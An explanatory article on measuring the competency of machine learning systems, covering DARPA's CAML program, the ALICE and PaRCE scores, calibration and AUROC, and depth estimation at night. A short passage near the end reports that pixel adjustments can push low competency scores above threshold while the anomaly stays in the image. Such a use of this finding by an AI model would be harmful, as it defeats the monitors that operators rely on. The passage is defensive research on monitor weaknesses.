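# Measuring the Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Using It to Enforce Reliability

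## What competency means for a machine learning system

The competency of a machine learning system is the probability that it performs acceptably on a given input or task. Engineers need to estimate it because a system that learns from example data, instead of following hand-written rules, returns an output for almost any input, including inputs it handles badly. For example, a car might avoid obstacles by using a neural network to estimate distances from the images of a single camera. At night the images darken and the estimates become less accurate, but the network still returns a figure such as 12 meters, with no indication that the figure is unreliable. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) uses a simulated car of this kind, in which darkness can lead the network to misjudge the distance to an embankment.

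The loss of accuracy can be large. *PromptMono* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on recordings of city driving in Oxford for Monodepth2, a widely used network that estimates depth from single images, after training only on daytime images. For points up to 40 meters away, its estimates were off by an average of 11.7 percent of the true distance by day and 47.7 percent at night. The share of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance fell from 86.7 percent by day to 35.1 percent at night. Newer networks do better in the dark, though not everywhere in the image. *OpenDepth* (2026) describes a network that still makes errors at night, when it shows nearby structure more sharply than distant structure. In a few extremely dark images, it also fails to place the sky at the greatest depth.

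The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a related fault on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone and has software that should detect when their view has degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare, or alerted the driver only just before impact. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, adds that the drivers may have been unaware that the car had met conditions it could not handle. The letter treats darkness separately, since headlights can deal with it, so the reduced visibility at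 issue is not simply nightfall. As in the example, though, the input got worse and the people relying on the output had little or no notice.

### What DARPA asked for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program in January 2019. DARPA's launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), explained that autonomous systems could not provide real-time feedback when weather or lighting changed their competency, and that their human partners could not sensibly trust them without it. The call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, added that users were relying on verification and validation, which means testing a system against its requirements, to predict how it would perform. DARPA considered this increasingly unrealistic for end users because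 both the systems and their surroundings had become so complex.

DARPA asked for four things in its call. First, a system should keep a memory of the conditions it has met in operation. Second, it should sort its own behavior into general patterns, which DARPA called strategies, and identify what triggers each one. The call's example is a self-driving car with the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." Third, the system should use this memory and these strategies to produce "competency statements" that a person can understand, covering both its strategy and its expected performance. Fourth, DARPA wanted a demonstration on military platforms. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reports contracts totaling $20.9 million for SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, with three years of research planned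 and then a year of demonstrations. Planer and Sierchio's simulated car came out of the BAE Systems work. The program is now complete, according to DARPA's *CAML* page.

The launch announcement illustrates a competency statement with a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars for a trip at night in the rain. The first car has distinguished people from inanimate objects with 90 percent accuracy over more than 1,000 runs, and the second with 99 percent accuracy over fewer than 100. A useful statement therefore includes both an estimate and the amount of experience behind it. In this example, the second car is still the better choice despite its shorter record. If it was right in 98 of 99 independent trials, the lower end of a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is about 94.5 percent, well above 90. If it had been right in 10 of 10 trials, the lower end would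 be 69 percent, and the choice would be difficult.

### Scores and how to check them

Much of the work on estimating competency concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or traffic cone. The last layer of a neural classifier computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest share, 0.84, is the softmax confidence, and engineers often read it as the probability that the answer is right.

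A softmax output of 0.84 may not mean an 84 percent chance of being correct, so it has to be checked against results. The outputs add up to one across the classes that the designers provided, so for a mattress on the road, softmax still divides the total among pedestrian, cyclist and cone. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores, and it has no separate output for "unlike anything in the training data."

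A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 succeed. Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, so a score can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for some of them. For example, a classifier might give 1,000 images a score of 0.9 and get 900 of them right, which matches the score exactly. But if 900 of the images were taken by day, with 846 right, and 100 at night, with 54 right, the classifier's accuracy is 94 percent by day and only 54 percent at night. The score of 0.9 is then far too high for the night images.

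A calibrated score can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. If a system is right nine times in ten, a score that always equals 0.9 is calibrated but is the same for every answer. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.4. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

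Acting on a score requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects the false positive rate. For a component that raises alarms, this rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Even at a rate of 1 percent, a monitor that checks ten harmless images a second would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. Papers differ over which cases they call positive, so the figure means little until the reader knows which convention applies. Where "positive" means an input the system can handle, the false positive rate is the share of inputs it cannot handle that the monitor wrongly accepts, which is usually a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

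Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, trace the uncertainty in a prediction to three sources. Data uncertainty comes from the inputs themselves. A classifier that must label objects red or blue will always be uncertain about purple ones, and a camera image can be too noisy for anyone to judge a distance from it. Model uncertainty comes from an imperfect fit between the network and the relation it should have learned, and it generally shrinks with more training data. Distributional uncertainty arises when inputs in operation come from a different source than the training data, as when a network trained on daytime images is used at night. An accurate competency estimate must account for all three. A score that reflects only image noise, for example, may be high for a sharp picture of something the training set never contained.

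### Competency on a single input

Classifier confidence deals in right and wrong answers. A distance estimate is practically never exactly right, so the car needs a definition with room for small errors. Rajendran and LeVine supply one. A model is competent at input x if

P(error < δ | x) > ε

The error is a number, zero or larger, that measures how far the model's output is from the truth; for the car, it could be the distance in meters. The error tolerance δ is the largest acceptable error, and ε is the probability that the user requires. Rajendran and LeVine call ε a risk threshold, which can be confusing because a higher ε is a stricter requirement. The left-hand side is the competency, and comparing it with ε gives a yes-or-no answer. The form comes from learning theory, where "probably approximately correct" describes a learner that very likely ends up close to the truth.

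On any one image, the distance estimate either is within tolerance or is not, and measuring the true distance would settle which. In operation the true distance is unknown, so the probability in this definition expresses the uncertainty that remains about it given the image and the model. A competency score is an estimate of that probability made without the right answer, and Rajendran and LeVine's ALICE score is one example. A single failure cannot refute a score of 0.9, but forty failures in a hundred cases with that score could.

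Ordinary confidence drops out as a special case. Let the error be 0 when the predicted class is the true class and 1 when it is not, which is known as 0-1 error, and choose any δ between 0 and 1. The error is then below δ exactly when it equals 0, that is, when the answer is right. So

P(error < δ | x) = P(predicted class = true class | x)

and the right-hand side is the accepted definition of a classifier's confidence. This is the true probability of a correct answer. The softmax confidence from the previous section is only an estimate of it, and often the two words get mixed up.

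Rajendran and LeVine set the error to infinity when the true class is not one the model can output. The mattress therefore counts as a failure under any finite tolerance, which seems right because the model cannot give the correct answer.

For the car, suppose the operator wants distances correct to within 1 meter with probability above 0.99, so δ = 1 m and ε = 0.99. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m by day and 0.6 m at night. By day, the tolerance is 3.33 standard deviations on each side, and an estimate falls within it with probability 0.999, so the network is competent. At night, the tolerance is only 1.67 standard deviations and the probability drops to 0.904, so the network is not competent, and roughly one estimate in ten is off by more than a meter. The largest standard deviation that would still meet the requirement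 is about 0.39 m.

| Condition | Spread | What counts as error | δ | Competency | Above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.3 m | Any gap | 1 m | 0.999 | Yes |
| Night | 0.6 m | Any gap | 1 m | 0.904 | No |
| Night | 0.6 m | Overestimates only | 1 m | 0.952 | No |
| Night | 0.6 m | Any gap | 2 m | 0.999 | Yes |

The last two rows apply different standards to the same network. Counting only overestimates as errors raises the night figure from 0.904 to 0.952, and this makes some sense for collision avoidance because an obstacle is more dangerous when it is closer than estimated. Widening the tolerance to 2 m lets the night case pass. Competency is relative to a standard that somebody chooses, so a claim that a system is competent means very little without the error function, δ and ε. Relaxing δ can let a system pass without making the car any safer, so a 2 m tolerance is defensible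 only if the car keeps enough distance to absorb a 2 m error.

This example assumes a normal distribution to simplify the arithmetic. At a requirement of 0.99, the answer depends on rare large errors, which may well be more common in practice than under a normal distribution. Real errors may also be biased in one direction. If the night estimates were on average half a meter too long, with the same spread of 0.6 m, the competency at δ = 1 m would be about 0.79.

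Depth researchers already use a measure of this form. Wang and colleagues report the share of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. This share estimates P(error < δ), where the error is the ratio between the estimated and true distances (the larger divided by the smaller) and δ is 1.25. It is an average over many pixels and images, so it describes a condition, such as daylight, rather than a single input, but it can still be compared with a required probability. Monodepth2 scores 0.867 by day and 0.351 at night, so it would meet a requirement of 0.8 only by day and would not meet a requirement of 0.99 in either condition.

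Some researchers define competence as something other than a probability. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann et al., 2025) computes a driving system's competence in a traffic scene as coverage × (1 − complexity). Coverage measures how often the scene's combination of elements, such as an intersection with a vehicle ahead, occurs in the training data, up to a desired number of examples. Complexity depends on the variety of things in the scene, the obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. A scene with half the desired number of examples and a complexity of 0.4 has a competence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This score is not a 30 percent chance of success, and the formula does not include δ.

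Such a measure is practical because it requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings and people can see why a scene scored low. Its weakness is the assumption that more examples bring better performance. Wang and colleagues report a counterexample from depth estimation, on a second set of recordings called nuScenes. When trained on daytime images, Monodepth2 placed 51.8 percent of its night estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Adding night and rain images to the training set reduced that figure to 10.5 percent. The network learns by comparing successive video frames, which relies on a surface keeping the same brightness from one frame to the next, and noise and poor visibility at night can break that assumption.

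### Competency on a task

A drive across town involves thousands of images and many decisions, and judging it takes more than one error tolerance. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines competency at the level of a whole task like this, for software agents that make decisions under uncertainty. Its running example is a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Sensors along the roads give uncertain information about the gang's location.

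| Element | Meaning | For the doughnut truck |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The algorithms, models and data that make the decisions | The route-planning software |
| Context | The constraints, hardware and surroundings the agent works in | The road network, sensors, traffic, temperature |
| Outcomes | The results that somebody cares about | Delivery time, interceptions by the gang, damaged doughnuts |
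| Competency standard | The benchmark for those outcomes | An expected delivery time, an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts |
| Evaluator | Whoever or whatever makes the comparison | A dispatcher, an engineer, a city official, or the agent itself |

An agent's competency is the degree to which it can achieve, in its context, the outcomes a standard requires. Israelsen and colleagues base an agent's self-assessment of its competency on five factors, including its past experience and the quality of its planning.

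The truck's processor is part of the agent's context, as is the weather, so the same software can be competent on one vehicle and fall short on another whose processor overheats or is too slow to work out a safe route in time. Competency depends just as much on the assigned task. Swapping the doughnuts for bread or medical supplies hardly changes the difficulty, so an agent that can deliver one can probably deliver the others. Telling the truck to save fuel or avoid potholes, when its designers never planned for that, changes what counts as success, so an agent that was competent may no longer be, even though its code hasn't changed.

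Standards can cover how the agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. One suggested standard for the truck is the number of police tickets and complaints it gets for its driving, so a truck that delivers on time can still fall short of the standards. The evaluation can take place before a run, when a dispatcher decides whether to send the truck; during it, if a road closes; or afterwards, to decide on repairs and upgrades. A useful result includes the conditions under which it holds. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a truck that can safely avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, with the roadside sensors at 0 to 30 °C.

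The parts of this definition have counterparts in the single-input one. The model is the agent, and the error function, δ and ε together make up the standard. But the competency for a single image can't be used as the competency for a stretch of driving. Suppose the car handles ten images a second and has a competency of 0.999 on each one. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 600 images in a minute within tolerance would be 0.999 to the power of 600, or about 0.55. Real errors are not independent, since an image the network gets wrong tends to come just before another it gets wrong. A single bad estimate may also do no harm if the next ones are good. The chance of a safe minute could therefore be much better than 0.55 or, in a long stretch of fog, much worse, and an engineer can't tell which from the per-image figure alone.

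Israelsen and colleagues trace the difficulty to the assumptions designers make about an agent's operating conditions. Designers cannot foresee everything, so every agent is exposed to conditions they did not consider. The agent should perform about as well as intended while the assumptions hold, but when one fails, the likelihood of competent performance drops, often drastically. Much of the practical problem is therefore to determine whether the assumptions currently hold.

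### Test accuracy and general capability

Developers usually report accuracy on a test set, a collection of cases held back from training. With 0-1 error, this accuracy estimates the model's average competency over the test distribution, which can hide low competency on some kinds of input. The nuScenes test set has 6,019 images: 4,449 from clear days, 968 from rainy days and 602 from the night. Monodepth2, trained on daytime images, put 85.0, 77.6 and 51.8 percent of its depth estimates, respectively, within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. Weighted by the number of images, the overall figure is 80.5 percent. The night results lower it only slightly because night images make up a tenth of the set. A fleet that drove half its hours on clear days and half at night would get 68.4 percent from the same network.

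What an evaluation leaves out can matter as much as the weights. The night test in *OpenDepth* excludes everything beyond 80 meters, so mistakes about dark skies barely affect the totals, although a person looking at the pictures would notice them. Rajendran and LeVine argue more broadly that real-world data often differ significantly from the curated sets on which developers evaluate their models, so it is unclear how well a test result predicts performance in use. Reporting results by patient group, as a medical journal does, would help, but only for the groups that were recorded. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) goes further, arguing that machine learning systems fail in deployment, not in benchmark accuracy. It proposes a "competence envelope," a boundary around the conditions in which a system remains competent, with a signal that estimates during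 operation where the system is relative to that boundary.

General capability is broader than the probability defined above, which concerns one input or one task under one standard. A system with impressive skills can therefore have a low probability on a particular case. People who watch someone perform one task well can usually guess what else that person can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Israelsen and colleagues quote, warns that this kind of guess does not work for AI systems. Israelsen and colleagues use "competencies" to cover both general skills and behavior on particular tasks.

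The reverse also holds and may be more useful for safety. Braat and colleagues point out that a trustworthy system need not always be able to cope, as long as people's trust in it matches what it can do. A car with a mediocre depth network can slow down or call for a human driver in time if it has a competency score that reliably falls when the depth estimates go bad. A car with a better network and no such score will be wrong less often, but it will continue at full speed when it is.

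## Estimating competency for a single input

The simplest competency score for a classifier is its softmax confidence, but this can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training set. Rajendran and LeVine's ALICE score (2019) also includes an estimate of how likely the input is to be in-distribution, meaning drawn from the same source as the training data. Pohland and Tomlin's PaRCE score (2024) does the same with different components. Both scores multiply two estimated probabilities and rest on the same short derivation.

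### A lower bound on competency

Let D be the event that the input x is in-distribution. The error can be acceptable when x is in-distribution and also when it is not, so competency is the sum of two terms:

P(error < δ | x) = P(D | x) × P(error < δ | x, D) + P(not D | x) × P(error < δ | x, not D)

The last factor is the probability that the network performs acceptably on an input from some other source. The training data can't supply it, so Rajendran and LeVine set it to zero, preferring to underrate a network than to overrate it. This is a debatable assumption, since networks can do well on mildly unfamiliar inputs. Dropping a term that is never negative leaves a lower bound:

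P(error < δ | x) ≥ P(D | x) × P(error < δ | x, D)

For example, suppose an image has a probability of 0.8 of being in-distribution, and the network has a probability of 0.95 of being right if it is. The network's competency on that image is at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the network were also certain to be right when the image is out-of-distribution, its competency would be 0.96. The bound can be too low by as much as P(not D | x), which is 0.2 here. This maximum gap is negligible for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones.

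The inequality holds for the true probabilities, but an estimator has to approximate them, and if it overestimates either factor, the product may exceed the true competency. P(D | x) is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how often foreign inputs occur. Suppose 1 percent of familiar images and 50 percent of foreign ones look as odd as x. Then P(D | x) is 0.66 if 1 percent of everything the camera sees is foreign, but 0.02 if half of it is. Neither ALICE nor PaRCE uses this rate. Their "in-distribution probability" is instead a score from zero to one for how typical the input looks.

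### ALICE

A classifier can only be right or wrong about a finite list of classes, which makes the second factor easier to handle. Rajendran and LeVine go through the classes one at a time, asking how likely each is to be the true one and whether the network's output would then be acceptable:

ALICE(x) = P(D | x) × Σ 1[error if c is true < δ] × p(c | x, D)

The sum runs over all classes c. The bracket equals 1 when the network's output would have an error below δ if c were the true class, and 0 otherwise. All the inputs to the calculation are features, the numbers the network computes in an internal layer. Rajendran and LeVine got the best results from the second-to-last layer.

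They calculate the score as follows:

1. **In-distribution term.** They group the training images by the class the network predicts and fit a multidimensional normal distribution to the features of each group. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance from x to each distribution. This distance is in units of standard deviation, so a gap counts for less along a direction in which the features vary a lot. To turn a distance into a number between 0 and 1, they take the share of training images that lie further from that distribution than x does, and keep the largest share over all the classes.
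2. **Class probabilities.** They train a second classifier, a logistic regression, on the same features and use its probability for each class. They chose logistic regression because its probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and found that other calibrated classifiers worked about as well.
3. **Error check.** For each class, they compute the error the network's output would have and compare it with δ.

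With ten equally common, well-separated classes, a typical image is closer to its own class than about 95 percent of the training images are, so its in-distribution term is about 0.95. The term is near zero for an image that is farther from every class than almost all the training images are.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where the softmax outputs were 0.84 for pedestrian, 0.11 for cyclist and 0.04 for cone, the second classifier gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the in-distribution term is 0.9. With 0-1 error, only "pedestrian" passes the error check, so the score is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The calculation uses the network's choice of class but not its softmax value of 0.84. If the user accepts any case in which the true class is among the network's top two, "cyclist" also passes and the score rises to 0.9 × (0.60 + 0.35) = 0.855.

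This flexibility about what counts as an error is an advantage over softmax. But ALICE sums over a list of classes, so it can't score the car's distance estimates as it stands. Rajendran and LeVine leave such numerical predictions to future work. PaRCE is also for classifiers.

### Tests of ALICE

Rajendran and LeVine use average precision to measure how well a score ranks competent cases above the others. They sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and record, at each competent case, what share of the cases up to and including that one are competent. The average of these shares is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking, it is roughly the share of competent cases in the whole set, so the same figure can be good in one test and poor in another. Where the result depends on δ, they average it over 100 values of δ to get the mean average precision.

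ALICE's largest gain over softmax on foreign inputs came with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Rajendran and LeVine mixed its test images with photographs of house numbers. When 90 percent of the images were house numbers, ALICE had a mean average precision of 0.868 and softmax had 0.458, against about 0.1 for guessing. When only 10 percent were house numbers, ALICE had 0.997 and softmax had 0.970, against 0.9 for guessing.

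In this test, though, the network counted as competent on any image whose true class it was trained on, even if it labeled a dog as a cat. Under this definition, every known class passes the error check, so the second classifier's probabilities add up to one and ALICE reduces to its Mahalanobis term. The result is good evidence that this term detects images from unknown classes, but the test did not measure whether ALICE can predict mistakes on images from known classes.

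The foreign images were also easy to tell apart. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called a related result "alarmingly good". That test compared gray handwritten digits with color photographs, and the reviewer suggested using two collections of photographs that resemble each other instead. House numbers are a harder case than gray digits, but they still don't look much like animals.

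Other tests used only familiar images and counted ordinary mistakes. The table gives the average precision with 0-1 error for two classifiers, each early and late in training. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) describes Trust Score, a rival method, as comparing the classifier with a modified nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image based on the most similar training images.

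| Classifier and training | Accuracy | Softmax | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits, 5 iterations | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Small network, digits, 200 iterations | 0.925 | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| VGG16, 100 classes of photographs, 1 epoch | 0.209 | 0.514 | 0.654 | 0.696 |
| VGG16, 100 classes of photographs, 100 epochs | 0.536 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

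ALICE's advantage over softmax is very large on the barely trained digit network and almost disappears once the network performs well. With cross-entropy as the error function instead, ALICE scored 0.978 and softmax 0.975 on a well-trained VGG16. Rajendran and LeVine explain that the advantage shrinks as the model improves because ALICE accounts for model uncertainty and softmax does not.

A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the second classifier may be much better than the network it evaluates. A logistic regression trained on its own got 94.6 percent of the digits right. Suppose a second classifier is right 95 percent of the time and the network 15.8 percent of the time, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 digits, the two would agree on about 150 of the network's 158 correct answers and on only about 5 of its wrong ones, so agreement would be an excellent sign that the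 network was right. But anyone who had this second classifier would do better to use it instead of the network, since it would get 950 digits right. Trust Score also uses its own classifier, and it does slightly better than ALICE on the same network.

Rajendran and LeVine don't report the second classifier's accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown. When they removed the error check, the score failed, for example on a network trained with 95 percent of the images missing for five of its ten classes. This result is inconclusive because, without the error check, the class probabilities again add up to one and the score no longer depends on which answer the network gave. A more telling test would replace only the second classifier, using the network's own softmax output instead.

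For a well-trained deep network, the two classifiers are probably similar. The network's last layer is already a form of logistic regression on the same features, so a second one adds little. ALICE also had no advantage over softmax where the classes overlap. On artificial data with 50 percent overlap between two classes, both methods had an average precision of 0.960.

Average precision depends only on how the scores are ranked. To check their values, Rajendran and LeVine sorted the scores into tenths and compared the scores in each group with its share of competent cases. They judged the match fairly good at several stages of training. A NeurIPS reviewer found the calibration experiments in the submitted version unsatisfactory and wanted a comparison with standard class probabilities.

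### PaRCE

Before PaRCE, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) estimated the lower bound much as ALICE does in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*. They used a second classifier for the class probabilities and fed Mahalanobis distances into another logistic regression to get the in-distribution term. PaRCE instead takes the class probabilities directly from the network's softmax output, on the reasoning that a network trained on one source of data estimates probabilities for inputs from that source. It uses an autoencoder for the in-distribution term.

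An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Pohland and Tomlin train one on the same images as the classifier, with a compressing half that has the classifier's architecture. The reconstruction loss, ℓ, measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. It should be low for the kinds of image the autoencoder practiced on and high for others. Using held-out images from the original source, they compute the mean loss μ and standard deviation σ for each class c. The score is

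PaRCE(x) = p_max × Σ p_c × [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)]

Here p_c is the softmax output for class c, p_max is the largest of these outputs, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The sum is the in-distribution term, and z is a constant that Pohland and Tomlin fit afterwards.

Suppose the softmax confidence is 0.9 and every class has μ = 1, σ = 0.2 and z = −2. The softmax outputs add up to one, so the sum reduces to a single bracketed term.

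| Reconstruction loss | Value inside Φ | In-distribution term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 |

An image with an average loss keeps its softmax confidence, and one with twice the average loss loses nearly all of it.

Pohland and Tomlin describe the bracket as the probability that the loss falls within the lowest N percent of the training losses, where z is the corresponding number of standard deviations. By that description, z = −2 would put the cutoff at μ + zσ = 0.6, below about 98 percent of the losses. In the table, however, the term falls to one half at 2μ + zσ = 1.6. The extra μ appears because the derivation subtracts the cutoff from the image's loss and then compares the difference with a distribution whose mean is μ. In practice, z is therefore a fitted constant rather than a percentile.

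This hardly matters with a single class, because fitting z makes up for the extra μ. In the example, the halfway point ends up three standard deviations above the mean loss, which is sensible. With several classes, one value of z can't suit them all. For a class with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the same z puts the halfway point at 1.8, eight standard deviations above the mean. The score would then be far more tolerant of unusual images in that class.

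To fit z, Pohland and Tomlin try values in steps of 0.05 and keep the one that brings the average score on the held-out images closest to the classifier's accuracy on them. This requires no foreign images, which helps because nobody can collect examples of everything a robot might meet. But the in-distribution term can then end up partly correcting for an overconfident classifier. If the softmax confidence averages 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.92, the term has to lower the average by 0.05, even though every held-out image is in-distribution. If the softmax average already matched the accuracy, any large enough z would fit equally well, including values so large that the score no longer depended on whether an image was foreign.

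### PaRCE against softmax, dropout and ensembles

Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with eleven other scores on three sets of images. The first set shows a simulated moon, which is uninhabited in the training images and has astronauts and buildings in the unfamiliar ones. The second set shows German speed limit signs, with the rare 20 km/h sign left out of training. The third set shows a park, with its woods and lawns in the training images and the area around its pavilion in the unfamiliar ones.

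Two of the rival methods combine several predictions. An ensemble uses separately trained networks, whose predictions tend to differ where the training data leave the answer uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by running it repeatedly with different units switched off at random. The table gives the AUROC for these two methods and for softmax, PaRCE and k-nearest neighbors, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images.

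| Images and comparison | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble | k-nearest neighbors | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar, correct against incorrect | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lunar, correct against unfamiliar | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Speed signs, correct against incorrect | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Speed signs, correct against unfamiliar | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
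| Park, correct against incorrect | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Park, correct against unfamiliar | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

PaRCE performs best on the astronaut images. With a threshold that catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar lunar images, it also flags 8 percent of the correctly classified ones, compared with 37 percent for k-nearest neighbors. Softmax flags all of them because it gives so many images a confidence at or near 1. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024), which also uses the score to steer a simulated lunar vehicle, reports that nearly all correctly classified images scored close to 1 and most unfamiliar ones scored below 0.3. Misclassified images scored almost anywhere from 0.3 to 1, so a high score does not rule out a misclassification.

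On the speed signs, PaRCE only ties with softmax, probably because a 20 km/h sign looks like the other signs apart from one digit, so the autoencoder can rebuild it well. The in-distribution term then stays near 1, and the score nearly equals the softmax confidence.

PaRCE can be worse at detecting ordinary mistakes than the softmax confidence it starts from. On the park images, its AUROC for separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones was 0.58, not much better than guessing. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a fitted constant before applying softmax, reached 0.87 there, but only 0.56 on the unfamiliar park images. An image can be easy to rebuild but hard to classify, or vice versa, and multiplying the confidence by the in-distribution term then ranks images in the wrong order.

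Pohland and Tomlin also report how well each score separates misclassified images from unfamiliar ones, but the AUROC figures for that comparison are inconsistent with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances. For PaRCE on the speed signs, they give an AUROC of 0.93 and a distance of 0.07. The distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores, and with a gap of 0.07, the AUROC can be at most about 0.57. The distances suggest that PaRCE separates the two groups well on the lunar images (0.71) and in the park (0.91), but hardly at all on the signs.

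The methods differ in speed, which matters on a vehicle. For each lunar image, softmax took 0.1 milliseconds, PaRCE 27, the ensemble 67 and dropout 270. A car that processes ten images a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so dropout would be too slow on the hardware used in these tests. For each speed-sign image, dropout took nearly seven seconds.

A second round of tests is closer to the problem of driving at night. Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation of familiar images. They grouped the changes by whether the classifier's resulting accuracy was high (above 90 percent), medium (50 to 90 percent) or low (below 50 percent). PaRCE separated high-accuracy from low-accuracy changes with an AUROC of 0.83 on the lunar images and 0.87 on the park and sign images. Softmax scored 0.57 on the lunar and park images and 0.80 on the signs, and ensembles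 scored between 0.68 and 0.73. K-nearest neighbors did worse than guessing on the signs, at 0.23, because it tended to rate the badly degraded signs as more familiar than the clear ones.

PaRCE has a clear lead here, but it would still raise many false alarms. To catch 95 percent of the images with low-accuracy changes, it would also have to flag 68 to 77 percent of those with high-accuracy changes. It also separated medium from low accuracy poorly in the park, with an AUROC of 0.57.

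### Scores for parts of an image

A single score for a whole image can make a robot stop, but it doesn't show which part of the image caused the problem. The regional version of PaRCE scores each part separately. A standard algorithm first divides the image into segments of similar appearance. Pohland and Tomlin then blank out one segment at a time and have a second network fill the gap from the surrounding picture. The average loss over the segment's pixels replaces ℓ in the formula, with new values for μ, σ and z. In images of the moon, the network can fill in missing ground from the ground around it, but it can't reconstruct an astronaut because its training images contained none.

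Pohland and Tomlin based the approach on their earlier comparison of five ways to find the regions responsible for a low score: cropping the image, masking segments, altering segments, computing how strongly the score depends on each pixel, and measuring reconstruction loss. The last two identified unfamiliar regions quickly and accurately.

In images containing something unfamiliar, regional PaRCE separated familiar from unfamiliar pixels with an AUROC of 0.98 on the moon images and 0.89 on the speed signs. PaDiM, an established method for locating defects and other anomalies, scored 0.98 and 0.86. On the park images, PaRCE scored only 0.74, while the best competing method scored 0.92. Pohland and Tomlin attribute this to the segmentation algorithm, which often divides complex outdoor scenes in odd places. The regional scores are probably best read as maps of familiarity. A patch of ground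 has no class prediction of its own to be right or wrong, so "competency" has a looser meaning here than for the whole image.

### How PaRCE can fail

The in-distribution term depends on autoencoders reconstructing unfamiliar inputs poorly, which isn't always the case. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) analyzes how they can reconstruct anomalies well, even ones far outside the range of the training data, and so miss obvious anomalies completely. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this because it rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing normal images but never penalizes it for reconstructing strange ones. Pohland and Tomlin's results show that the assumption held for astronauts and a pavilion, but engineers would need to check it again for each new autoencoder and setting.

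It is also possible to raise the score deliberately without fixing the image. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) wanted to explain low scores by showing users a similar image with a high score. One of their methods adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score while keeping the picture looking much the same. It pushed 80 percent of 600 low-scoring lunar images and 98 percent of 600 speed sign images above the threshold with very little visible change, leaving the astronaut or the noise in place. This takes deliberate calculation with access to the network, so chance variations in a camera image are unlikely to have the same effect, but the score offers little protection against an attacker.

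Searching among the codes inside the autoencoder instead of among the pixels produced better explanations. This search nearly always found a high-scoring image, and the images it found were more realistic. A multimodal language model was much better at naming the cause of the original image's low score when it received such an image along with the original.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

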